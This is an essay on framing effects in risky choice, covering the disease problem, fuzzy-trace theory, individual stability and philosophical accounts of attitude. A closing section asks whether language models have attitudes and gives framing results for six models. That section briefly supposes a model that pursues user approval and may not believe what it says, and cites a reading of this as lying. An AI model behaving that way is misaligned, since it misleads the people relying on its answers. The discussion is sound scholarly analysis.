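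The balance of good and bad news could equally explain those 14 points, because completing a description both supplies the missing facts and evens out its tone. In their simplest forms, the lower-bounding hypothesis and the explicated valence account make identical predictions for all 18 combinations, so no analysis of DeKay's choices can separate them. The results with "exactly" and with trained participants favour tone or gist. Mandel also found that people are less likely to read "at least" into an incomplete gamble than into an incomplete sure option. This favours tone or gist too, because the gamble's wording influenced DeKay's participants more than the sure option's did.

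None of the three versions of fuzzy-trace theory predicts the ten points that remain. Prospect theory can accommodate them if "saved" and "die" still set different reference points when the rest of the description is the same, but it can't explain why the effect vanishes without the zero component. The rescaled model explains both results by dropping the idea that people sort descriptions into a few simple categories. DeKay suggests that fuzzy-trace theory and the explicated valence account could both benefit from allowing for degrees in how positive words are.

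People who read that 200 will live and 400 will not have the same facts in either frame, so the most ordinary explanation for their different choices, different expectations about survivors, is unlikely. They may have a lasting aversion to the thought of people dying, which "die" evokes more strongly than "not saved", or they may only prefer the gentler phrase. DeKay compared different people in the two frames and warns that such results need not hold for individuals, so his data don't show whether the same person would respond to the wording in the same way again.

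## Whether framing goes with understanding and stays stable in a person

If people follow the wording because they have no view, framing effects should be largest among those who understand the problem least. The effects should also vary from one occasion to the next in the same person, like the unstable answers in Converse's surveys. If people are instead responding to what the wording means to them, the effects could grow with competence, and someone who shows them once should tend to show them again.

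These predictions don't distinguish between all the views. A sceptic who attributes framing effects to a habit of picking the pleasanter wording would also expect them to recur, and fluent readers may have a stronger habit of this kind than young children. But if framing effects grow with understanding, they are hard to explain as confusion.

### Children and intelligence agents

Reyna and Ellis (1994), in *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making*, gave framing problems to preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders. The younger children attended to the differences in amount and showed no framing effect. The older children avoided risk when the problem described gains and sought it when the problem described losses. Traditional theories of development, in which children progress from intuition to calculation, imply the opposite. Reyna stresses that fuzzy-trace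 theory predicted this result in advance. Random answers don't easily explain the younger children's lack of a framing effect, since they did respond to the amounts.

Later evidence is mixed. Reyna and colleagues claim that framing effects emerge over the same years in which numerical skill grows, and they cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Defoe and colleagues in support. However, *The combined role of task, child's age and individual differences in understanding* cites an experiment in which Schlottmann and Tring found significant framing effects in children as young as five. Schlottmann and Tring presented the frames differently, so the age at which the effect appears may depend on the task.

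*Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (Reyna, Chick and colleagues, 2014) compared how intelligence agents, college students and adults who had finished college answered 30 problems in gain and loss frames. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The other adults, chosen to resemble the students, were generally as biased as the students and sometimes more so. A manipulation derived from fuzzy-trace theory made the students look as biased as the agents, which suggests that students can read the problems as agents do but are less inclined to.

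According to The Psychologist, the researchers concluded that meaning and context matter more in experts' risky decisions as they gain experience. The comparison can't establish that experience caused the difference, because people who become intelligence agents may have been more susceptible to framing before they started the job. But it does show that professional practice in risky decisions doesn't protect people from framing.

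### Accountants and the reflection test

Accountants provide a harder test because they work with numbers and learn the standard theory of rational choice. Reyna and colleagues recruited 259 certified public accountants, with an average of 11 years' experience, and 648 students. Each person answered one problem in a gain frame and one in a loss frame. One problem was about a disease and the other about a business, so that people would not notice how similar they were. The instructions stressed that all the numbers were exact.

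Among the students, 30% chose the gamble in the gain frame and 65% in the loss frame. Among the accountants, the figures were 42% and 78%. The accountants gambled more often, but the frame shifted both groups' choices by about 35 percentage points. The effect was slightly smaller for business problems, but the reduction was no larger for accountants than for students.

Participants also took the cognitive reflection test, which has three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One asks for the price of a ball when a bat is a dollar dearer and the pair sells for $1.10. Many people answer 10 cents, but the ball costs 5. The framing effect, in percentage points, varied with the number of correct answers as follows:

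| Group | None correct | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 19 | 38 | 36 | 44 |
| Accountants | 33 | 30 | 56 | 25 |

The effect was significant at every score. Among students, it was more than twice as large for those who solved all three puzzles as for those who solved none. The accountants showed no steady trend.

The students' results could mean that reflective people rely more on gist, but careless answering could produce the same pattern. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis, warns that people who choose at random can appear to have a particular attitude to risk. In a framing experiment, random answers pull the percentage who gamble in each frame towards 50%, which shrinks the effect. If 57% of the students who solved no puzzles chose at random and the rest chose like the top scorers, 39% would gamble in the gain frame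 and 58% in the loss frame, fairly close to the actual 34% and 52%.

Either explanation is a problem for a sceptic who attributes framing to guessing. If the weakest students did answer more randomly, their guessing reduced the framing effect.

### Working memory

Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010), in *Memory reflected in our decisions*, tested whether framing depends on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. They had 86 undergraduates check sums while remembering letters, then answer one version of the disease problem on a scale from 1 (definitely the sure option) to 7 (definitely the gamble). Across the 85 results they analysed, the average answer was 3.33 in the gain frame and 4.28 in the loss frame.

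The effect of the frame depended on memory capacity (p = 0.023). For people one standard deviation above average, the statistical model predicted answers of 3.06 in the gain frame and 4.80 in the loss frame. For people one standard deviation below average, it predicted 4.81 in the gain frame and 3.67 in the loss frame, a framing effect opposite to the expected direction.

Fuzzy-trace theory can explain why people with less working memory would show a small framing effect, but not why they would show a reversed one. The reversal may be due to chance, since each frame had only about 40 people, who each gave one answer. The published figures also don't agree well. The two gain-frame predictions imply that someone of average capacity would answer about 3.9, well above the group's actual average of 3.33.

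Corbin and colleagues mention a finding by Stanovich and West that also points in this direction. Students with higher scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, showed slightly larger framing effects, contrary to Stanovich and West's prediction. Corbin and colleagues also discuss a contrary result from Cokely and Kelley, who found that people with more working memory more often chose the option with the higher expected value. In that study, one option was usually worth more than the other, whereas in the disease problem the two options have the same expected value.

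### Whether numeracy and careful thought reduce framing

Skill with numbers does seem to make people less susceptible to framing when they judge a single percentage. *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (Peters and Levin, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated students whose exam results were given as either 74% correct or 26% incorrect. The wording influenced less numerate people more.

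To see whether this extends to risky choices, Peters and Levin gave 108 students five problems modelled on the disease problem. Each student saw only one frame, stated a preference on a seven-point scale, and later rated the sure option and the gamble separately. In the three problems where framing had a clear effect, it shifted preferences by about 1.3 points among the less numerate and 1.0 among the highly numerate, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

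Highly numerate and less numerate students showed framing effects of similar size, but the effects seem to have arisen differently. Among the highly numerate, students' ratings of the two options predicted their preferences fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.45. Among the less numerate, the correlation was only 0.09, and the frame was the best predictor.

This is some of the best evidence for the sceptic, because a choice that has almost nothing to do with how a person rates the options doesn't look much like an expression of their attitudes. A supporter of fuzzy-trace theory could reply that the contrast between "some" and "none" matters most when people see the options side by side, so separate ratings may miss it. The highly numerate students may also just have been better at making their later ratings agree with their earlier choices, as Peters and Levin acknowledge.

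Asking people to think harder has not reliably reduced framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, asked half of their participants to justify their choices and still observed substantial framing effects. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, found that 62% of 190 people chose the option their frame favours, against the 50% expected by chance. *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* lists Mandel and Kapler's study among those that found no link between framing and a liking for effortful or open-minded thinking, but it lists about as many that found one. Some of these studies counted choices in one frame, while others measured whether people gave the same answer in both.

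### Whether fuzzy-trace theory explains too much

Fuzzy-trace theory accommodates these results by distinguishing three kinds of competence. Experience makes people rely more on gist, which strengthens framing effects. Numerical skill makes them more sensitive to expected value, which affects their choices only when the options differ in expected value. Reflection helps them give the same answer to two equivalent problems, but only if they notice the equivalence.

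With this many factors, a theorist could explain almost any correlation between ability and framing. Reyna has made a similar argument about memory, that saying memory is constructive except when it isn't does not support a theory unless the theory predicts when each will happen. By the same standard, fuzzy-trace theory must specify when competence will increase framing and when it will reduce it.

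Framing partly goes with understanding. When each person sees only one frame and the options have equal expected values, greater numerical skill should not remove the effect, according to the gist-based theory. The results from accountants fit this prediction. A large study in which numerate people ignored the frame under those conditions would be strong evidence against the theory.

With the same weights as for the disease problem, the formal model predicts that 55% of people will take the gamble in the first part of the Allais problem and 88% will take the riskier option in the second. The observed figures were 54% and 90% among Reyna and colleagues' students, and 55% and 85% among the accountants.

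The theory's claims about reflection are harder to refute. After finding that framing increased with students' reflection scores, Reyna and colleagues suggested that reflection can amplify gist. If reflection can both amplify gist and suppress its effects, the theory can fit either a positive or a negative correlation between reflection and framing, unless the theorist commits to one beforehand.

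### Whether the same people respond to the frame again

The longest study of individuals, *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018), compared the scores of 146 people who took a set of decision tests at 19 and a revised set at 30. Overall scores correlated at 0.50, but scores for resisting framing correlated at only 0.17.

The tests themselves explain part of this weakness. At 19, people answered five pairs of questions, of which only two contrasted positive and negative descriptions. The reliability of this test, estimated from how well the questions agree with one another, was just 0.19. At 30, people answered 14 pairs and the reliability was 0.70. (It was 0.62 in the 2007 study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues that introduced the longer test.) The usual correction for measurement error divides the correlation by the square root of the product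 of the reliabilities:

0.17 / √(0.19 × 0.70) ≈ 0.47

So susceptibility to framing could be moderately stable. But with 146 people, the uncorrected correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.32, which means the corrected one could be from almost zero to nearly 0.9.

The longer test has problems too. In *A reassessment of the Resistance to Framing scale*, Geiger, Vintr and Rachev (2022) gave the test to 245 Bulgarian and 261 North American students, who saw the two frames about ten minutes apart. Its reliability was 0.46 in the Bulgarian group and 0.51 in the North American group, and most correlations between individual problems were close to zero. A student whose answer to the disease problem changed with the frame was hardly more likely than other students to change their answer about, say, a cancer treatment.

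The test also ignores the direction of the change. A person who moves two points towards the gamble in the loss frame gets the same score as one who moves two points away from it. The scores therefore mix framing with erratic answering, and a person's score could be stable because they answer erratically each time. Because people see both frames, the test measures whether they stay consistent, which is different from resisting the first frame they see, as Geiger and colleagues note.

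More reliable tests may be possible. Geiger and colleagues report that Berthet raised the reliability of a risky-choice test from 0.15 to 0.74 by using eight problems instead of four and giving the two versions of each problem slightly different stories. Doubling the number of equally good problems should raise reliability only to about 0.26, so most of the improvement must have come from other changes, such as the new stories or a different sample.

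### Why a strong average says little about one person

A framing effect can be very reliable in a group even when individuals' scores are not. Suppose four people rate a gamble in both frames, and the loss frame raises their ratings by 0, 0, 2 and 2 points. A week later, the loss frame raises the same people's ratings by 0, 2, 0 and 2 points. The average rise is one point both times, but the correlation between the two weeks is zero. With 400 people in the same proportions, the average would be very precise, but the correlation would still be zero.

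The reason is that reliability depends on differences between people:

reliability = variance of people's true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

Suppose the frame's true effect averages one point across people, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so almost everyone has a positive effect. If the error on a single problem has a standard deviation of 1.2, the reliability is 0.09/(0.09 + 1.44), or about 0.06. About one person in five would show no effect or a reversed one on any given problem. Averaging over 14 problems would raise the reliability to 0.47, close to what Geiger and colleagues found.

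Reliability can therefore be low either because people have no lasting tendency to follow the frame or because nearly all of them have the same one. Converse's respondents were divided over the issues, which made their low correlations easier to read as missing attitudes. When most people lean the same way, a low correlation is much weaker evidence that they lack a lasting tendency.

The accountants and students illustrate the difficulty. The first and third rows below show what people did. The other rows show what would happen if each person's answers to the two problems were unrelated, given the share of each group that gambled in each frame.

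| Group | Sure gain, risky loss | Risky gain, sure loss | Same kind of option twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, actual | 46% | 12% | 42% |
| Students, if unrelated | 45% | 11% | 44% |
| Accountants, actual | 44% | 8% | 49% |
| Accountants, if unrelated | 45% | 9% | 46% |

Reyna and colleagues emphasise that people were four to six times as likely to switch with the frame as against it. This is good evidence that the frame affected the groups, but it is no evidence that people divide into those who follow frames and those who hold to one view of risk. Knowing how someone answered the first problem would barely have helped predict their second answer.

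### Whether people keep the same values for gains and losses

In prospect theory, framing effects come from lasting values, so its supporters can also look for stability in the value function and probability weights. Glöckner and Pachur (2012) fitted the theory to each person's choices in two sessions a week apart. Each parameter correlated across the two sessions, especially in a simple version of the theory. Parameters fitted to individuals also predicted their choices better than a single set used for everyone, which suggests the differences between people were not just noise.

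In *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences*, Zeisberger, Vrecko and Langer (2012) estimated the prospect theory parameters of 86 people twice, a month apart. The estimates for the group as a whole were very stable, but those for a third of the individuals changed significantly. Changes in the parameters can exaggerate changes in preferences, because different combinations of parameters can describe very similar choices.

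Other studies of attitudes to risk also find moderate to high stability. In *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment*, a fitted risk preference had an average correlation of 0.57 between visits among people without a psychiatric disorder. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports that risk aversion and probability weighting were highly stable and matched people's accounts of their financial decisions, but not most of those in other areas of life. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, analysed 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents and found that stability varied widely. Self-descriptions were generally more stable than behaviour in tasks.

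Some of the values that prospect theory attributes to people therefore seem to stay stable from one week to the next. But these studies measure how people choose once the gains and losses are clear. A person could keep the same value function and still measure gains and losses from the expected deaths on one day and from the number of people now alive on another.

A person who takes the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame may have switched by chance rather than because of the frame. In the accountants' study, 301 students switched that way and 75 switched the other way. If chance produced all 75 reverse switches, it could also have produced about 75 of the 301 usual ones, or roughly a quarter. To show that one person has a lasting tendency to follow the frame, researchers would need to give that person many problems in both frames, on separate occasions and with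 different stories, and score the direction of each switch.

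## When predictable sensitivity counts as an attitude

Even if researchers showed that one person reliably follows the frame, they would not have shown that the person has an attitude. People have many lasting tendencies that express no view of what they choose, such as ordering whatever is at the top of the menu.

However, an attitude doesn't require prior thought. The entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that adults can think about only a few of their beliefs at once, and that many beliefs are as mundane as the belief that one has a head. A student who has never thought about epidemics could still bring an attitude to the disease problem. The difficulty is deciding which lasting tendencies are attitudes.

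### The argument in premises

The argument from predictable framing to real attitudes has four premises:

1. Changing the frame moves people's answers in a predictable direction.
2. If people's answers move predictably, something lasting in those people helps to produce the answers.
3. Anything lasting in a person that helps to produce their answers is an attitude.
4. The attitude that produces an answer is an attitude to whatever the question asks about.

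If all four are true, the students had an attitude to the two programmes.

The evidence for premise 1 is strong for groups but much weaker for individuals, because one person's answers to two framing problems are barely related. Premise 2 is almost certainly true, since English wording can't sway someone who doesn't read English, so the effect must depend partly on the reader. But the premise establishes little, because the ability to read English is also lasting and helps to produce every answer, and it isn't a view about epidemics.

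Premise 3 is false for the same reason, and other predictable respondents make this clearer. Suppose some people always pick the first option. If a questionnaire lists the sure option first in the gain frame and second in the loss frame, these people will produce a framing effect of 100 percentage points without reading either option. If the researchers randomise the order, the effect will disappear. Someone who says yes to everything will agree that the government should adopt programme A and also that it should reject programme A. An observer could predict all these answers even though the respondents have no view on the question.

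Bryan Wilder, who writes a blog about what he calls "LLM psychology", warns that an observer can make any behaviour look rational by crediting the agent with sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. We could do this with the first group by saying it strongly prefers whatever comes first. Wilder concludes that "raw predictability isn't enough" and that attributing beliefs is useful only when we have some standard for what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances.

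### The comparison with a visual illusion

Visual illusions are a more favourable comparison for people who think framing effects reflect attitudes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but the one with fins that open outwards looks longer than the one that ends in arrowheads. This error is very predictable, but nobody concludes that viewers have no impression of length. If a researcher lengthens either line, viewers' estimates of it rise. The researcher can also measure the illusion by lengthening the line with the arrowheads until the two look equal. This doesn't work with someone who always answers "the left one", because no change to the lines would alter the answer.

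In principle, researchers could measure a frame's effect in the same way, using lives instead of length. With the 1992 parameter values for prospect theory, the gamble in the gain frame is worth as much as saving 174 people for certain. In the loss frame, it is as bad as 313 certain deaths, or 287 survivors. Changing the frame therefore shifts the gamble's value by 113 survivors. The figure for a real group could be different. But if enough extra survivors can cancel the effect of the wording, people must be considering the number of lives as well as the wording.

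The comparison also creates a problem for the defender, because the illusion persists when viewers know that the lines are equal. It therefore shows how their vision represents length, not what they believe about it. Similarly, in some framing effects, the sure option may still look better to someone who no longer thinks it is. To tell whether a person's sensitivity to framing reflects an attitude or only an appearance, we need to know how it relates to their other thoughts and actions.

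### Conditions beyond predictability

Four further conditions help separate attitudes from other predictable tendencies. They don't define an attitude, and a real attitude might fail one of them.

The shift should depend on what the words mean, not on surface features such as the order of the options or the presence of a particular word. This requirement excludes people who always pick the first option or always say yes. The framing effect mostly meets it. DeKay found the effect whichever option came first. Describing the sure option as "400 people are not saved" made his participants less likely to choose it, so they were not simply drawn to the word "saved".

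A person who responds to meaning should also respond to new wordings with the same gist. If "200 people will be saved" appeals to someone because some people are certain to live, then "a third of the patients will definitely go home" should appeal to them too. If only the original sentence has this effect, the person may just have learned a response to that sentence. In group results, the effect also appears in problems without numbers and in problems about fish, crops and savings. These results don't rule out a habit of choosing the option that sounds like good news, though, because that habit would also respond to meaning and so extend to new wordings.

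To exclude that habit, we can ask whether the shift is related to the person's other judgments and acts. Hardisty, Johnson and Weber, in *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, asked 898 Americans to choose between otherwise identical products or services, one of which included a surcharge for its carbon emissions. Calling the surcharge a "tax" instead of an "offset" changed the preferences of Republicans and Independents but not those of Democrats. An attitude to taxes explains why the label mattered only to people with certain politics, which a general taste for pleasant wording doesn't. This is good evidence that a frame can engage an existing attitude, although "tax" and "offset" may also suggest different things about where the money goes. The evidence from problems like the disease problem is less favourable, since less numerate students' choices were almost unrelated to their ratings of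 the options.

Finally, an attitude should be able to change in response to relevant reasons. The philosopher Grace Helton makes a similar argument about belief, discussed in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026). Helton holds that people are obliged to change a belief when they have strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. She concludes that a state that evidence can't change is not a belief. Stubborn people can still have beliefs on this view, because it requires only that they be able to change their minds.

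Some reasons do overcome framing effects. People avoid the worse pair of money gambles when they see the combined figures, and they ignore the frame when their choice will be repeated many times. They find it harder to act on being told that two descriptions are equivalent. But the equivalence only gives them a reason to answer both questions the same way, not a reason to favour either programme. Someone who remains torn after learning of it may still be responsive to reasons.

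### What the attitude is about

Premise 4 can fail even if a student meets all these conditions. The student may firmly hold that saving some people is better than saving none. They would say so if asked, feel relief at news of survivors, and support a rescue that could save only a few. This principle makes 200 survivors better than none, which counts against the gamble's bad outcome. But it does not rank the two programmes, because it does not determine how much risk is worth taking for a chance to save all 600. The student can therefore hold the principle without having an attitude to either programme, just as someone who hates being late has no attitude to the 8:14 train until they learn when it arrives.

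The student may form a view of programme A while reading about it, but if they reject the same programme when the questionnaire describes it by its deaths, their view applies to the programme only under one description. Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, which Schwitzgebel (2000) discusses in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, is similar. Pierre says in English that London is ugly but denies it in French. His answers are reasonable because he doesn't know that "London" and "Londres" name the same city. The student's answers are harder to defend, because they know that there are 600 people and could work out the other description by subtraction.

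Bartels applies the distinction between principles and particular policies to public opinion. He accepts that citizens have meaningful values and beliefs but denies that these are complete and coherent enough to amount to definite policy preferences. He calls the result "democracy with attitudes", the title of his 2003 chapter. In one of his examples, three experiments in the 1970s found that 44% to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but only about half as many would "forbid" it. Because the two answers describe the same policy, this example is closer to the disease problem than the welfare question is. People may dislike both communists and forbidding things, and the wording may determine which dislike has more influence.

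These figures don't show that most citizens lack a preference about such speeches. If 46% would not allow the speech and 23% would forbid it, the wording may have swayed as few as 23% of people, and the other 77% could have taken the same position on both questions. The disease problem is better evidence for Bartels's view, because its framing must have swayed at least half of the students.

Bartels also describes a principle that people hold without accepting everything it implies. In a 1996 survey, about 40% of Americans agreed that the law should always leave abortion to the woman's choice. A year later, 39% of these respondents favoured a law against certain late-term abortions. Such people can have a strong attitude to personal choice without having a settled ranking of abortion laws.

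The distinction matters in practice when voters have to decide. In 1997, Houston voters rejected a ban on affirmative action in city contracting and hiring by 55% to 45%. Polls suggested that they would have approved a measure with the same legal effect if it had been worded as a ban on discrimination and "preferential treatment". Bartels sees no sensible way to identify the public's true opinion in cases like these. A defender of preferences could reply, with Kahneman, that voters have preferences about framed measures. But a city has to adopt one policy, and these preferences don't determine which one.

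### How theories of attitude treat the case

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have an attitude, and their disagreement matters more for the programmes than for the principle.

On Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, believing something means roughly matching the stereotype of a person who believes it. People who believe there is beer in the fridge tend to say so, look there when they want a beer, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if they find none. The more of these dispositions a person has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that the person has the belief. *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* (2013) extends the account to attitudes in general.

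A student who would choose A in the gain frame and D in the loss frame matches the stereotype for valuing human life but only partly matches the stereotype for preferring the sure programme. Schwitzgebel calls such cases "in-between". One of his examples is Ellen, who sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine but correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when referring to a man. He thinks that once we have described when she does each, there is no further fact about what she really believes. On this account, asking which programme the student really prefers would be equally pointless. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) reject the account, including Schwitzgebel's claim that it handles in-between cases better than its rivals.

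Interpretationists, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that people have whatever attitudes best explain their behaviour. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the view, a person's desires are the goals that their actions promote, and their beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. An interpreter might first suppose that the student wants the most survivors and reads "200" as "at least 200", which makes both choices rational. If the framing effect persists when "exactly" is added to the numbers, the interpreter has to attribute different values, such as a desire for guaranteed rescues and an aversion to guaranteed deaths. Those values are worth attributing only if they predict the student's other choices better than a habit of picking good news does.

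Wilder describes a test, from work with his student Khurram Yamin, that could help the interpreter. If a belief summarises everything an agent knows about an uncertain situation, then the agent's actions should depend on the situation only through that belief. Applied to framing, this means that once we know how many survivors a person expects from each programme, the frame should not help us to predict their choice:

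P(gamble | expected survivors, frame) = P(gamble | expected survivors)

If the equation holds, the frame works by changing beliefs. Otherwise, it changes something else, which could be a value or only a reaction to tone. Mandel's original results fit the equation, since he found no framing effect among people who read the numbers as exact. Later experiments with the word "exactly" suggest that the equation fails.

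Representationalists, as Schwitzgebel defines them in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, hold that believing something requires a mental representation with a suitable content and a suitable causal role in the person's thinking. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2018), which defends a version of this view, adds that the role depends on how people acquire, store and change beliefs. If fuzzy-trace theory is correct, the student has a stored value about saving lives and a representation of the options as "some" and "none", and both help to cause the choice, which would make the attitude to the principle real. The student probably had no stored representation of one programme as better than the other, and so no attitude to the programmes before reading about them. But choices alone don't reveal what people store. Schwitzgebel also objects that representationalists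 commit themselves to a cartoon sketch of the mind, and that it is hard to specify which representations play the relevant role.

### Fragmented attitudes

In the fourth theory, what a person can use depends on the question. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a man called Jack whose neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, lives in apartment 23-H. Asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. Asked who lives in 23-H, he can't produce her name. We can't predict both answers by saying simply that he believes she lives there, or that he doesn't. Elga and Rayo therefore use an "access table", which lists the information that is immediately available to a person in each kind of situation. A table for the student might look like this:

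| Question | What is accessible | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which programme, described by lives saved? | Some people are certain to live, or perhaps nobody will | Sure option |
| Which programme, described by deaths? | Some people are certain to die, or perhaps nobody will | Gamble |
| If 200 of the 600 live, how many die? | 400 | No choice required |
| Which programme, with both descriptions side by side? | The two sure options have the same result | No settled choice |

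The table is more informative than calling the student confused. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks bearded men from line-ups but helps a police artist draw a beardless man, and a second witness who does the opposite. Both are confused about the beard, but they will behave differently. Similarly, a minority of people in framing experiments gamble in the gain frame and take the sure option in the loss frame. Their table would have the first two choices swapped.

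A theorist could abuse this method by giving every sentence its own row, so that the table lists the student's answers without explaining them. Elga and Rayo require enough rows to account for the person's behaviour but few enough to describe it systematically. One row for "described by lives saved" captures something general if it covers wordings that the student has never seen. If each new wording needs a new row, there is little reason to speak of an attitude.

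Elga and Rayo also deny that having information available in one situation is enough for belief. They would attribute a belief only if the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour people associate with that belief. By this standard, the student values saving lives but probably has no preference between the programmes.

The theory has trouble with people who know that the descriptions are equivalent and still want A in one frame and D in the other. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo represent a state of mind as a family of credence functions, which are sets of degrees of belief, with one for each choice situation. The person then maximises expected utility:

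EU(option) = Σ P_c(outcome) × u(outcome)

The degrees of belief, P_c, can vary with the situation c. But if someone expects the same survivors in both frames, these numbers are the same, and a single utility function u will rank the programmes the same way in both. To allow the reversal, u must also vary with the situation. In *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021), the philosopher Andy Egan welcomes the idea of fragmented values but asks how to model them and by what standards we could call them rational. Without an answer, the theory better explains framing effects that come from failing to see the equivalence than those that persist after people see it.

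### Whether models have attitudes

Philosophers have started to ask the same questions about language models. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models do. If a slight change to a prompt can make a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing a goal. They suggest two replies.

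On one view, each session with a model produces a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. A model that chooses option A under one frame and option D under the other, in separate sessions, would then be two consistent agents. This view is too permissive, because no evidence from separate sessions could count as inconsistency. It also doesn't explain why the agents in different sessions shift in the same direction. Wilder likewise asks whether beliefs belong to the model, to the model with particular instructions, or to the model with a whole conversation. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by presenting both frames in a single conversation. If the model still reverses its choice, the agent in that conversation is itself inconsistent.

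The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varied outputs, and that the model may not believe what it says. This could explain a framing effect, because people who prefer the sure option are more likely to describe it by the lives it saves. A model that detected this preference could choose the same option. But its stable attitude would then be toward the user's approval, and its answers would not be evidence of its view of the programmes. Goldstein and Levinstein describe such instability as evidence of lying, but that interpretation requires some independent sign that the model believes something else.

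Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine a broader argument from unstable behaviour, which they call the robustness strategy:

1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should perform well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at some task of that type.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity.

Their main objection is that a system can have a competence that its performance doesn't show. Models have struggled to count the r's in "strawberry", for example, but this may be because they receive words in chunks rather than letter by letter. People also make systematic mistakes without lacking the capacity involved. Many say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the story is about Noah.

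This reply works well for capacities such as arithmetic, where a competent system could miss the right answer. It is weaker for attitudes, because treating the frame as interference with a model's performance assumes that the model has a view to interfere with, which the sceptic denies. The comparison with people does establish some parity, since anyone who denies that a model has a view because its answer changes with the frame should say the same about the students. But a sceptic about framing may accept that conclusion.

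Another of their examples is an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon then refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models gave this answer even when users changed the riddle so that the mother had died. A model could also have learned the published answers to the disease problem. Researchers could test for this in the same way, by changing the numbers so that the sure option is clearly worse. In the gain frame, a model that had only learned the pattern would still choose the sure option, but one that cared about survivors would not.

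Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we can sometimes attribute beliefs and desires to models if we understand these states in undemanding terms that don't imply consciousness. That removes one obstacle to saying that models have attitudes, but even an undemanding attitude must be more than a reaction to wording.

Some researchers hope to avoid these difficulties by looking inside the model, often with probes, which are small programs trained to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activity. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes can't yet distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on for present purposes. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is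 at stake. They also don't see how probes could reveal fragmented beliefs, which differ between contexts. To distinguish belief, acceptance and fragmented belief, researchers need to vary the evidence, the stakes and the prompt, including its wording and order, and observe what the model does.

Wording matters even for probes. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on affirmative statements to detect truth from a model's internal activity. Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that it failed on negated statements, so it had not found a general representation of truth. A probe that seems to find a preference for saving lives in prompts about people who "will be saved" could fail in the same way when the prompt describes people who "will not die".

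Friedman and Duede think researchers can answer many of the pressing questions about models from behaviour, without settling whether models have mental states. But behaviour may not be enough for framing. Some theories of the disease problem predict the same choices for every wording in DeKay's experiment, although they attribute different things to the people who make those choices. If two explanations of a model's choices also make the same predictions, researchers will need evidence from inside the model, collected under more than one frame, to tell them apart.

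## Framing effects in the choices of language models

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found that GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, showed a framing effect on classic problems from psychology (recounted by Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026, in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*). Researchers have since tested dozens of newer models, often on problems written for those tests.

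### Sure options and gambles

Chandramouli and Gernand wrote four problems with the structure of the disease problem. The things at risk are 600 people, a fund of $600,000, 600 units of city equipment and 600 hectares of forest. The sure option saves a third of what is at risk, and the gamble saves everything or nothing. The gamble has a one in three chance of success in two of the problems, and a chance between 10% and 50% in the other two. Six models answered every problem in both frames, 30 times each in separate conversations. Including answers to paraphrases and other variations, the models made 11,519 choices.

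In some conversations, the model could open at most two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing. The table gives how often the model chose the sure option in each frame without cards, and the framing effect (the gain-frame share minus the loss-frame share) at each card limit.

| Model | Sure choices without cards, gain / loss | Effect without cards (points) | Two cards | Three cards | Four cards |
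|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

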